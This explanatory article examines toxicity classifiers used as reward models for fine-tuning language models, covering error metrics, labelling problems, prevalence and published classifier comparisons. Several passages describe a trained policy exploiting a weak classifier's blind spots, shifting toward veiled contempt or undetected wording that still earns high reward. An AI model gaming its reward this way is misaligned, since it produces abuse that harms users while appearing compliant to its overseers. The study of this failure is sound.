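# Toxicity classifiers as reward models: sensitivity, specificity and the tendency to predict "non-toxic"

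## What a toxicity classifier measures and how its score becomes a reward

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be insulting, hateful, threatening or otherwise abusive. Publishers and platforms use these classifiers to sort comments for their moderators. People also use them to train language models. The language model writes answers, the classifier scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make answers with low toxicity scores more likely. In this setup, the classifier is the reward model and the language model being trained is the policy.

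Using the classifier's score as a reward works only if the classifier catches abuse when the policy writes it. A small or weakly trained classifier can fail at this by labeling nearly everything non-toxic. The failure can be hard to notice because such a classifier almost never flags harmless text, and the policy gets a good reward for the abuse that goes undetected.

### What the score means

Toxicity is a loose concept, and its best-known definition comes from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective API, a free web service for scoring comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 241 papers that use or study the service, points out that the human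 raters followed a broader rule. The public definition requires both rudeness and a likely exit, while the rating instructions accepted either. A classifier that copied its raters perfectly would therefore measure something broader than the published definition.

The classifier converts a text into a logit, a number that can be positive or negative and of any size. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts a logit z into a probability between 0 and 1, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5. Texts whose probability is at or above a threshold are labeled toxic. Many classifiers instead produce two logits, one for "toxic" and one for "non-toxic", and the softmax function converts them into two probabilities that add up to 1.

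Toxicity classifiers differ in whether a high score means toxic or non-toxic. In nicholasKluge's *ToxicityModel* (2023), a small English classifier built to serve as a reward model, a positive logit means non-toxic. In the model card's example, a user asks for insults to use against a brother. A polite refusal scores 9.612 and a list of insults scores −7.300. Applying the logistic function to these scores gives non-toxic probabilities of about 0.9999 and 0.0007. In Perspective API, 1 is the toxic end of the scale, and anyone who confuses the two conventions will train a policy to be abusive.

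Much of the public training data also comes from Jigsaw. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that shut down in 2017, and about 160,000 from Wikipedia talk pages, which 5,000 crowd-workers rated. According to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, each Civil Comments label is the share of annotators who found the comment toxic. Jigsaw's public competition on this data converted these shares to yes-or-no labels, and *P3 ConversationsToxicityDetection*, a notebook that reproduces the rules, gives the cut-off as 0.5. A comment that four raters in ten found toxic (a label of 0.4) therefore counted as non-toxic, and flagging it lowered a classifier's score.

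Hartmann and colleagues advise against reading a Perspective API score of 0.7 to mean that seven in ten readers would find the comment toxic. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real stream of comments, and the resulting scores track neither severity nor agreement among readers.

### The main kinds of classifier

Researchers have used Perspective API as their default toxicity classifier for most of a decade, but Jigsaw will end the service after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the model behind it, which has about 102 million parameters and is tiny by the standards of language models. Its developers trained it on 38 million human-labeled comments, most of them in English. It reads raw bytes instead of words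 from a fixed vocabulary, which helps it handle misspellings and emoji.

The service's limitations matter more once its score is used as a reward. It takes one short text without the surrounding conversation. Hartmann and colleagues say it scores only the first 501 characters, so an answer that opens with a polite paragraph and then becomes abusive can get a low toxicity score. They also cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

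RoBERTa classifiers are the usual open alternative. Developers fine-tune RoBERTa, a pretrained text model, on labelled comments to make a classifier that anyone can download and keep fixed. The developer group s-nlp fine-tuned its *roberta toxicity classifier* on around 2 million Jigsaw examples, according to the model card. The Detoxify family, whose model card is *unbiased toxic roberta*, consists of models for three Jigsaw competitions. Training on Jigsaw's data also gives these classifiers Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to Detoxify's documentation, which Hartmann and colleagues quote, the models score profanity as toxic regardless of tone or intent.

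Guard models are newer and larger, and they classify exchanges instead of isolated comments. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical set, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and names Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma as predecessors. The model receives a written safety policy and the dialogue so far, then labels either the user's latest message or the assistant's reply as safe, controversial or unsafe. Context helps a great deal, since "yes, go ahead" can be harmless or appalling depending on the question before it. But "unsafe" covers much more than "toxic". In the Qwen policy, insults, threats and hate speech share one of nine categories, and the other eight include matters such as weapons instructions and copyright. Some developers also use guard models as rewards.

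### One round of fine-tuning

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used a simple version of this procedure in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Their prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence openings from the web that easily lead GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to produce toxic continuations. The policy, a large version of GPT-2, continued each prompt with at most 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). Perspective API scored the continuation for toxicity, and the reward was 1 minus that score, so a score of 0.2 gave a reward of 0.8. The training algorithm then changed the policy's weights to make continuations with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. The process then repeated with the next batch of prompts.

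The prompts are deliberately toxic because if the policy never writes anything toxic during training, the algorithm has no toxic text to penalize. Hugging Face's *trl documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, also recommends toxic prompts for the same exercise with a RoBERTa classifier as the reward.

Nothing so far obliges the policy to make sense. A model that met every prompt with "Thank you, what a lovely thought" would collect nearly full marks. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

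total reward = R(x, y) − β · log [ P(y | x) / P₀(y | x) ]

Here R(x, y) is the classifier's reward for answer y to prompt x, P is the probability the policy now gives that answer, P₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets how strongly drift from the starting model is penalized. Suppose the classifier gives an answer a reward of 0.9, but the answer is now 20 times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.3 and the total falls to about 0.6. The average of the logarithm of P/P₀ over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Some implementations adjust β during training. Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning* describes one that scales β to hold the divergence near a chosen target.

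Researchers usually update the policy with one of two algorithms. One is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the reward and makes tokens more likely when they lead to more reward than predicted. PPO also clips each update to limit how far one batch of scores can change the policy.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the group, by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then shifts the model towards answers that scored above the group's average, without needing a second network to predict the expected reward. The method comes from a paper on mathematical reasoning, according to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*. *Text Detoxification* (2025) applies GRPO to rewriting toxic sentences, using a reward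 that combines a classifier's probability that the rewrite is non-toxic with the rewrite's closeness to the original meaning.

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 with this procedure, using PPO. They sampled four continuations per prompt, took the highest toxicity score in each set of four, and averaged these across prompts. The average fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 after it, but the text became less fluent. When they instead scored the text after every sentence and rewarded each sentence for the change it made to the score, the average fell to 0.081 and most of the lost fluency returned. Perspective API supplied both the reward and the final toxicity scores, so the results are good evidence that the policy learned to raise its Perspective reward and weaker evidence that a human reader would find less abuse in its text.

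### Training a reward model on pairs

Developers can train a reward model on single labelled texts, as with the Jigsaw comments, or on pairs in which one text is preferable to the other. The usual objective for pairs is the pairwise loss, −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the preferred text and r₂ the score of the rejected one. *Reverse Constitutional AI* (2026) uses this formula to produce toxic data on purpose, treating the more toxic answer as the preferred one; for detoxification, the less toxic answer is preferred. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred text leads by 2 points, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the preferred text trails by 2 points. Adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged because the formula uses only the difference between scores. Training on pairs therefore ranks texts but does not set a zero point between toxic and non-toxic, so a positive score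 does not necessarily mean "non-toxic".

### Counting the errors

This example uses 100 toxic texts, 100 non-toxic texts and a classifier with its threshold at 0.5. "Positive" always means toxic, whether a model's reward favors toxic or non-toxic text. The numbers are invented, but they show the pattern of a classifier that misses many toxic texts.

| | Flagged as toxic | Left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
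| 100 toxic texts | 40 true positives | 60 false negatives |
| 100 non-toxic texts | 5 false positives | 95 true negatives |

These four cells form the confusion matrix. Sensitivity is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, here 40%. Specificity is the share of non-toxic texts that it does not flag, here 95%. Some papers, such as *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), instead report the false negative rate (100% minus sensitivity, here 60%) and the false positive rate (100% minus specificity, here 5%).

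Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which here gives 0.40 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.35. If lowering the threshold to 0.2 makes the same classifier flag 75 of the toxic texts and 20 of the non-toxic ones, sensitivity rises to 75%, specificity drops to 80%, and J rises to 0.55.

A classifier that labels every text "non-toxic" flags none of the 100 toxic texts and none of the 100 harmless ones. Its sensitivity is 0%, its specificity is 100%, and J is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. J is also 0 for a classifier that labels every text "toxic", because neither classifier separates toxic texts from harmless ones. The all-"non-toxic" classifier still has an accuracy, or share of correct labels, of 50% on this balanced set and 95% on a set of 1,000 comments of which 50 are toxic.

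AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the probability that a random negative example gets a lower score than a random positive one. The 200 texts make 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs, and if the toxic text has the higher toxicity score in 8,500 of them, AUC is 0.85. Ties count as half, so a classifier that gives every text the same score has an AUC of 0.5.

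AUC can be perfect even when J is 0. If every toxic text scores 0.3 and every harmless one 0.1, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing, so J is 0. But AUC is 1, and a threshold of 0.2 would classify all 200 texts correctly. So a classifier that labels everything non-toxic may be unable to distinguish toxic texts from harmless ones, or it may rank them well but have a bad threshold, and the labels alone don't show which. Published figures often don't settle this either. The s-nlp card reports an AUC of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.76 (F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flagged texts that are toxic), but neither number determines the sensitivity.

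### Why a reward is harder than a filter

A content filter that misses an abusive comment lets that one comment through, but a reward model that misses an abusive answer rewards it as good behaviour, and the next update may make that answer more likely. The classifier also stays fixed while the policy's outputs change. Wu and colleagues note that PPO does not update the reward model and that Perspective API was not trained on their policy's outputs.

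People do something similar when a classifier checks their comments before publication. AI Business' *Jigsaw says its AI-based comment moderation service now processes 500m requests* describes a study of 400,000 comments in which 34% of users edited their comment after a toxicity warning. Only 54% of the revised comments met the community's standards, and some users found wording that the model could not detect. A policy can learn such wording without intending to evade the classifier, because the update reinforces whatever scores well.

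Text that scores well may include a good deal of abuse. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective API systematically misses implicit hate speech, which relies on background knowledge instead of slurs. *DSCD* (2025), a paper on another detoxification method, goes further and claims that a RoBERTa scorer only registers whether certain words from its training data appear. That is too strong as a general statement. The paper offers it to explain why its results look worse when GPT-4o is the grader, and doesn't test it separately. But a classifier that relies heavily on vocabulary, even if not entirely, can still miss abuse that contains no slurs.

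Suppose 1,000 answers from the starting policy include 80 with open insults, all of which the classifier flags, and 40 with veiled contempt, all of which it misses. Its sensitivity on this text is 80 out of 120, or 67%. Training then removes the open insults, and the remaining kinds of answer become proportionally more common, so veiled contempt now appears in about 43 of every 1,000 answers. The classifier still misses all of these, so its sensitivity on the policy's text has fallen to 0% even though its weights have not changed.

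## Measuring sensitivity and specificity against labelled text

A classifier's sensitivity depends on the text it scores, so a figure measured on news comments or tweets may not hold for the answers a policy writes. *HateDay* (2024) ran public hate speech detectors on a labelled random sample of 240,000 tweets from a single day, and they did much worse than on standard academic test sets. Anyone who plans to use a classifier as a reward should therefore test it on answers from the policy they are about to train.

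### Drawing the sample and fixing the threshold

The starting policy generates answers to the prompts planned for training, with the same length limit and sampling settings as in training. The tester gives a random sample of the answers to human raters, who should not see the classifier's scores because the scores could sway them. The tester then picks a threshold using one part of the labelled answers and reports sensitivity and specificity on the other. All answers to the same prompt go into the same part, because they tend to be similar and a threshold fitted to some of them partly fits the rest.

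Results are somewhat too good when testers choose a threshold on the same labelled text they use to report them. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), which compares toxicity detectors on posts about romance games for women, chose Perspective API's thresholds by maximising F1 on its labelled posts and then reported results on the same posts. The thresholds were 0.28 for Weibo and 0.20 for Reddit. Fitting a single threshold to many posts probably inflates the results only a little.

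The gain is bigger when developers choose a setting separately for each test set. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts controversial texts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the 8-billion-parameter model an average F1 of 90.0 on seven sets of English prompts, using whichever mode did better on each set. Averaging the same results with one mode throughout gives 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose). PolyGuard, a guard model with no such switch, averaged 87.0, so Qwen3Guard scores higher only when its mode is chosen separately for each set.

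### Whose labels count as the truth

Ground-truth labels usually come from a vote. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) labels a comment in the Civil Comments data "toxic" if at least half of its raters found it toxic, the same cut-off as in Jigsaw's competition. Two-thirds of the comments have exactly four raters, so two votes are often enough. If 30% of all readers would find a comment toxic, there is about a 35% chance that at least two of four random raters will too. The comment would then be labelled "toxic", though a large panel would label it "non-toxic". With four raters, a comment that 60% of readers would find toxic has an 18% chance of being labelled "non-toxic".

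A stricter cut-off, such as three votes in four, labels fewer texts as toxic, and those texts are mostly blatant. Measured sensitivity therefore tends to rise even though the classifier is the same. Dropping disputed texts tends to have the same effect. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, kept only the Civil Comments posts on which all annotators agreed, and Perspective API missed 20.9% of the hateful ones. This figure covers only easy cases, whereas a policy will also write borderline texts.

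Individual raters are a useful benchmark for classifiers. Yue compared one random rater per comment with the majority of that comment's other raters. The single rater flagged 59.5% of the comments the others called toxic and 6.5% of the rest. A classifier with 60% sensitivity on this kind of text therefore does about as well as one person. But one person is a poor standard, because single raters flagged 10.0% of all comments and the majority of the other raters agreed with only about four in ten of those flags (calculated from the rates above).

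The context shown to raters matters even more. The original raters read each comment alone. Other researchers collected new labels for 9,903 replies from raters who also saw the comment being answered. Yue reports that these raters called 1.2% of the replies toxic, while the original raters had called 7.2% toxic. A chatbot's prompt corresponds to the earlier comment, so raters should see it. A classifier that reads only the answer will make errors from missing context. The test should count those errors, because training will reward the policy for them.

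The raters' own views affect the labels too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), an overview of research on moderation, describes a study in which annotators with stronger racist beliefs tended to let anti-Black language pass and to mark African American English as toxic. Adding raters from the same pool makes their average rating more precise but doesn't remove this kind of bias.

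A tester should find out why raters disagree before settling the disagreement by vote. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic language in context, separates its annotators' disagreements into annotation errors and differences of perspective, among other causes. A second look can fix errors. When the disagreement comes from perspective, the developer has to decide whose view the policy should follow, and preferably write down that decision before anyone labels the test set.

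A guard model's score depends heavily on the rule used to label the text. On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts to chatbots, the largest Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another safety test set, strict mode does better, with an F1 of 91.4 against 76.0 in loose mode. The weights are identical in both modes, and the differences come from where each dataset sets the boundary between safe and unsafe text.

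### A second classifier as the standard

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often let another classifier decide what counts as toxic. The RealToxicityPrompts benchmark, as described on AIMS's Stanford page of the same name, measures how often a model continues a sentence with text that a toxicity classifier flags. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) used s-nlp's RoBERTa classifier as the ground-truth reward for detoxification, on prompts that Perspective API had scored above 0.3. This was reasonable because they were testing whether they could reconstruct a known reward from the trained model's behaviour, but it would not be a reasonable way to test whether the RoBERTa classifier recognises abuse.

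A standard of this kind can also change without notice. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of Perspective API, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. So about half the flags from a classifier that reproduced the old labels perfectly would be wrong under the new ones. Hartmann and colleagues also criticise turning Perspective scores into labels at an arbitrary threshold such as 0.7, often without reporting it.

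Large language models are the obvious replacement, but they introduce a different error. Yue used Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate 1.25 million news comments on the same scale the human raters had used. Haiku labelled 22.3% of the comments toxic, the crowd labelled 7.6% toxic, and about 4.9% were labelled toxic by both. A classifier that matched the crowd perfectly would therefore appear to have a sensitivity of 4.9 / 22.3, or 22%, when tested against Haiku's labels. Someone who trusted that figure would try to fix under-flagging that doesn't exist.

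### How errors in the standard distort measured sensitivity

Medical researchers have long studied the problem of measuring accuracy against an imperfect standard, since most diagnostic tests are also judged against one. The effect on measured sensitivity and specificity depends on whether the classifier and the standard make their errors independently.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 answers, 500 are truly toxic, and the classifier and the labelling standard make independent errors. The classifier has a true sensitivity of 60% and a true specificity of 98%. The standard has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It labels 450 of the toxic answers as toxic, but also 475 of the 9,500 harmless ones, so more than half of the 925 answers labelled "toxic" are harmless. The classifier flags 60% of the 450 and 2% of the 475, or about 280 answers. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 280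 / 925 = 30%, half the true value. Its measured specificity falls only slightly, from 98.0% to 97.7%.

The same standard and classifier give a very different result on a balanced set of 5,000 toxic and 5,000 harmless answers. The standard marks 4,500 of the toxic answers and 250 of the harmless ones as toxic, and the classifier's measured sensitivity is 57%. When toxic text is rare, a standard that is slightly too quick to label text toxic will make a good classifier appear to miss most abuse.

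Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested formulas for undoing the damage. The one that worked best in their simulations is

corrected sensitivity = (g · Sp − b) / (e − N · (1 − Sp))

Here N is the number of texts, g is the number the classifier flags, b is the number of flagged texts that the standard labels non-toxic, e is the number of texts the standard labels toxic, and Sp is the standard's specificity. In the example, g is 490, b is 210.5 and e is 925. The formula gives (465.5 − 210.5) / (925 − 500) = 255 / 425 = 60%, which is the true sensitivity.

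The correction works this well only because the standard's specificity is known exactly. If the tester assumes 94% instead of the true 95%, the corrected sensitivity is 77%. At 92% it is 192%, which is impossible. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also got impossible values when prevalence was below 10%, as it is for toxicity in most policies' answers. The corrections in Sherwin's *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (2022) divide by the standard's Youden's J, so they too become unstable when the standard is weak. When toxicity is rare, it is safer to spend the money on better labels. One cheap improvement is to have a second person check every text that the first rater called toxic, since all the false "toxic" labels are among those texts.

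Measured sensitivity is too high when the labels share the classifier's errors. Suppose 100 toxic answers consist of 60 open insults and 40 pieces of veiled contempt, and the classifier flags 54 of the insults and none of the rest. Its sensitivity is 54%. If the labels instead come from a second classifier that also relies on vocabulary, and that classifier catches all 60 insults but none of the veiled contempt, the 40 veiled answers are labelled "non-toxic". The first classifier's failure to flag them then counts as correct, and its measured sensitivity is 54 / 60 = 90%.

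Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that the correction formulas fail when errors are correlated in this way. Correlated errors can also bias comparisons between classifiers. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found in simulations that the measured difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors closely tracked those of the reference standard and the other's did not. A comparison of Detoxify with a language model meets this condition when the labels come from another classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, and the bias favours Detoxify.

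Human raters can also share a classifier's blind spots, especially if they work fast and look for rude words. But they don't share training data with it, and several of them can label the same text. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, a paper on medical tests that depend on experts' readings, recommends that studies estimate the readers' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Two independent labels on each of a few hundred answers are enough for a rough estimate.

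### How many toxic texts the test needs

Only the toxic texts count towards the estimate of sensitivity. If the classifier flags a share p of n toxic texts, an approximate 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n). If it flags 125 out of 250, the estimate is 50% plus or minus 6 points. If it flags 5 out of 10, the margin grows to 31 points, and the classifier could be anything from nearly useless to fairly good.

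At 5% prevalence, a tester needs about 5,000 labelled answers to find 250 toxic ones. The other 4,750 are enough to measure a specificity of 99% to within about 0.3 points. A large test set can therefore give a precise estimate of specificity but only a rough estimate of sensitivity.

The simple formula is unreliable when the measured rate is close to 0% or 100%. If the classifier flags none of 10 toxic texts, the formula gives a sensitivity of 0% plus or minus 0, while the Wilson interval, which Umemneku Chikere and colleagues use, runs from 0% to 28%. The simple interval is also too narrow when the texts include several answers to the same prompt, because 250 toxic answers to 25 prompts contain less information than 250 toxic answers to 250 prompts. Yue had the same problem with comments under the same article and calculated the intervals by resampling whole articles. When the texts are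 a policy's answers, the tester can resample whole prompts.

One rater would need about 43 hours to label 5,000 answers at the speed achieved in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026). In that study, two researchers checked 1,874 machine-labelled conversations in about 16 person-hours, or roughly 31 seconds each, and changed 169 labels. They checked only the 1.5% of conversations that a second model had picked out, so they could not measure how much toxicity the first model had missed in the rest.

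Testers can estimate sensitivity with fewer labels by labelling the flagged answers and a sample of the unflagged ones. Say a classifier flags 200 of 10,000 answers. Raters label all 200 and find 160 toxic. They also label a random 980 of the 9,800 unflagged answers and find 15 toxic, which implies about 150 among all 9,800. Estimated sensitivity is 160 / (160 + 150) = 52%, from 1,180 labels instead of 10,000. The interval is wide, roughly 41% to 68%, because the estimate of missed toxic answers is based on only 15 texts. Sampling more heavily among unflagged answers with middling scores narrows it. Yue's audit method works on this principle and stays unbiased because the chance of selecting each comment is known.

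### Prevalence, accuracy and F1

Unlike sensitivity and specificity, precision (the share of flags that are correct) depends directly on the proportion of text that is toxic. The table compares a classifier with 50% sensitivity and 99.2% specificity, one with 95.2% sensitivity and 74.0% specificity, and one that always answers "non-toxic". The sensitivity and specificity of the first two come from tests of small reward models, and the other figures are calculated.

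| | 50% / 99.2% | 95.2% / 74.0% | Always "non-toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's J | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 5% toxic: accuracy | 96.7% | 75.1% | 95.0% |
| 5% toxic: correct flags | 77% | 16% | no flags |
| 5% toxic: F1 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 50% toxic: accuracy | 74.6% | 84.6% | 50.0% |
| 50% toxic: correct flags | 98% | 79% | no flags |
| 50% toxic: F1 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0 |

The 16% comes from a set of 10,000 texts, 500 of which are toxic. The classifier flags 476 of the toxic texts and 2,470 (26%) of the 9,500 harmless ones, so 476 of its 2,946 flags are correct. At this prevalence, raising specificity by one percentage point corrects 95 classifications, while raising sensitivity by one point corrects 5. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces the wider mistake of ignoring prevalence to psychological research on the base-rate fallacy. Almost any classifier's flags will look trustworthy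 on a balanced test set, which many benchmarks use.

Accuracy is the least useful measure for anyone worried about missed abuse. When 5% of texts are toxic, the classifier that catches 95.2% of them is 20 points less accurate than calling every text non-toxic, which catches none. On the Reddit posts in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, OpenAI's moderation service had an accuracy of 95% and a sensitivity of 6%, while Perspective API had 93% and 39%. These figures imply that about 4% of the posts were toxic, so calling every post non-toxic would have been about 96% accurate, higher than either service. The weighted F1, which averages the F1 of both classes by their size, was 0.94 for both services.

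F1 on the toxic class alone is better, but it can also mislead because it leaves out true negatives, the harmless texts correctly labelled non-toxic. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. On a balanced set of 200 texts, a classifier that calls everything toxic has 100 true positives, 100 false positives and no false negatives, so its F1 is 200 / 300 = 0.67. That is slightly above the 0.66 of the cautious classifier in the table, even though the cautious classifier has a J of 0.49 and the one that calls everything toxic has a J of 0.

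F1 penalises a classifier that always predicts "non-toxic" only if toxic is the positive class. Some reward models treat non-toxic as the positive class, because a high score means good behaviour. Always predicting "non-toxic" then gives an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced set and 0.97 on a set that is 5% toxic. Readers can't tell from an F1 score whether the classifier detects toxic text unless they also know the positive class and the prevalence. Sensitivity and specificity together show whether it does, and readers who know the prevalence can calculate the other metrics from them.

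### Error rates of current classifiers

Yue's comparison is the largest recent one that gives both error rates. It tests classifiers against crowd votes on 1.25 million news comments, 7.6% of which were labelled toxic. Specificity and Youden's J are calculated from the published true- and false-positive rates.

| Classifier and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, 0.6 | 34.8% | 98.8% | 0.34 |
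| Detoxify-unbiased, 0.6 * | 69.5% | 98.2% | 0.68 |
| s-nlp RoBERTa, 0.5 * | 76.2% | 97.3% | 0.74 |
| martin-ha DistilBERT, 0.5 * | 49.8% | 98.5% | 0.48 |
| CardiffNLP offensive language, 0.5 | 77.4% | 89.6% | 0.67 |
| Dynabench hate speech, 0.5 | 16.0% | 94.2% | 0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, own judgement | 65.1% | 81.2% | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, own judgement (5% sample) | 74.5% | 76.8% | 0.51 |
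| Qwen2.5-7B, own judgement | 92.2% | 45.9% | 0.38 |
| One human rater | 59.5% | 93.5% | 0.53 |

The models marked with an asterisk lead partly because their training data included Civil Comments labels. s-nlp's classifier has learned to predict how the Civil Comments raters vote on this kind of comment, which doesn't show that it judges toxicity better than a person. The Dynabench model detects hate speech, which is narrower than toxicity, and this partly explains its 16%.

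Most of the small classifiers lean towards "non-toxic". Detoxify at 0.6 misses about two-thirds of the toxic comments and almost never flags a harmless one. The threshold causes some of this. When Yue lowered it until Detoxify flagged as many comments as the crowd did, sensitivity rose to 54.2% and specificity fell only to 96.2%. Precision would not have revealed the low sensitivity, because Detoxify at 0.6 and the s-nlp classifier are both right in about 70% of their flags, though one catches more than twice as much toxicity as the other (arithmetic).

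The language models lean the other way, and Yue identified the word "you" and related words as one reason. Among comments the crowd called non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12.1% of those with no such words and 50.9% of those with four or more. A single human rater's flag rate rose from 5.9% to 10.0% between the same two groups. To test whether the word itself was responsible, Yue replaced "you" with "they" in clearly harmless replies deep in a thread, and Haiku's flag rate on them fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. Haiku did not show the same bias on a set of human–chatbot dialogues, which matters for a reward model because chatbots constantly address their users.

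In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostility in online arguments about AI, the detector flagged 32 of 654 posts that people had labelled non-toxic. Thirteen of these false positives criticised AI products or companies with profanity or strong words, and nine disagreed with the other side without insulting anyone. A developer can review errors this way in an hour or two and see what kind of harmless answer the policy would learn to avoid.

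Published results for guard models often include only F1. On English replies, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives averages of 67.5 for LlamaGuard4-12B, 79.9 for WildGuard-7B and 83.7 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, again with the better mode chosen for each set. On a balanced set, an F1 of 67.5 could come from a guard that catches 51% of unsafe replies with hardly any false alarms, or from one that catches all of them but flags 96% of safe replies (calculated from the definition of F1). These two guards would train very different policies. *TRACE* (2026), a newer benchmark for guard models, reports false positive and false negative rates alongside F1, and others should do the same.

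### Implicit abuse, identity terms and dialect

Sensitivity also varies widely between kinds of toxicity, and an overall figure averages over these differences. *Lost in Moderation* tested classifiers on balanced sets in 2024. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of hateful statements that mostly avoid slurs, Perspective API missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Amazon's service missed 51.9% of the hateful texts and Microsoft's missed 63.9%. On the more explicit Civil Comments posts, Perspective missed 20.9% of the hateful texts and flagged 3.3% of the harmless ones. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was still 0.83, so it ranked the texts fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful ones.

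The audit's team also read a sample of the missed texts. Implicit wording was among the most common causes of misses, and positive words such as "lucky" and "health" shifted scores towards harmless. For Perspective API, 11% of the codes the team assigned to missed texts were "no hate", meaning they disagreed with the dataset's label. The true miss rate is therefore probably a little lower than 75%, but still very high.

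Identity terms cause the opposite error. Hartmann and colleagues recount that Jigsaw's own early tests found that Perspective API scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. The 2024 audit swapped identity terms while keeping the rest of each sentence fixed, and terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores of every service it tested. Google's service made this error most, flagging 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful and half harmless. Its sensitivity on these texts is close to perfect, but it can't usefully separate the hateful from the harmless because it reacts to the topic.

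Dialect has a similar effect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2019 study in which classifiers trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity model's false positive rate was higher for African American English than for standard American English at every threshold except the extremes. Moving a shared threshold cannot remove this gap. Using such a classifier as a reward model would teach the policy to avoid the dialect.

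Earlier functional tests such as HateCheck (2021) probed some of these weaknesses with short, purpose-written sentences, such as negated insults and reclaimed slurs. They can still quickly reveal a serious fault, but they did not cover dialect or implicit hate, and they are little help in estimating how often a fault will matter in a policy's answers. That estimate requires enough labelled answers of each kind. With 30 toxic answers that use only implicit wording, a measured sensitivity of 50% has a margin of error of plus or minus 18 points.

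## Four small reward models and how often they flagged toxic text

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) tested four small reward models on the same 500 comments. One labelled every comment non-toxic, while another caught nearly all the toxic comments but also flagged a quarter of the harmless ones. The team then fine-tuned language models with these rewards, so the study shows both how often each reward model erred and the effect of training on it.

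The study, which appeared at the 2025 COLM conference on language modelling, investigated whether an outsider who has only a fine-tuned model can work out what reward produced it, rather than which classifier to choose.

### Estimating a reward from behaviour

Whereas reinforcement learning uses a reward to produce behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and estimates a reward that would explain it. The method dates from work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000 and is common in robotics. If a chatbot answered a question rudely before fine-tuning and politely afterwards, the reward is presumably higher for the polite answer, and many such comparisons narrow down what the reward depends on.

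Joselowitz and colleagues used the maximum-margin version of inverse reinforcement learning. It describes each text by a list of numbers, called features, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The algorithm averages the features over the fine-tuned model's texts and over other models' texts, then looks for the weights that put the fine-tuned model's average score as far as possible above the others. The squares of the weights may add up to at most 1, because otherwise the algorithm could double the gap by doubling every weight.

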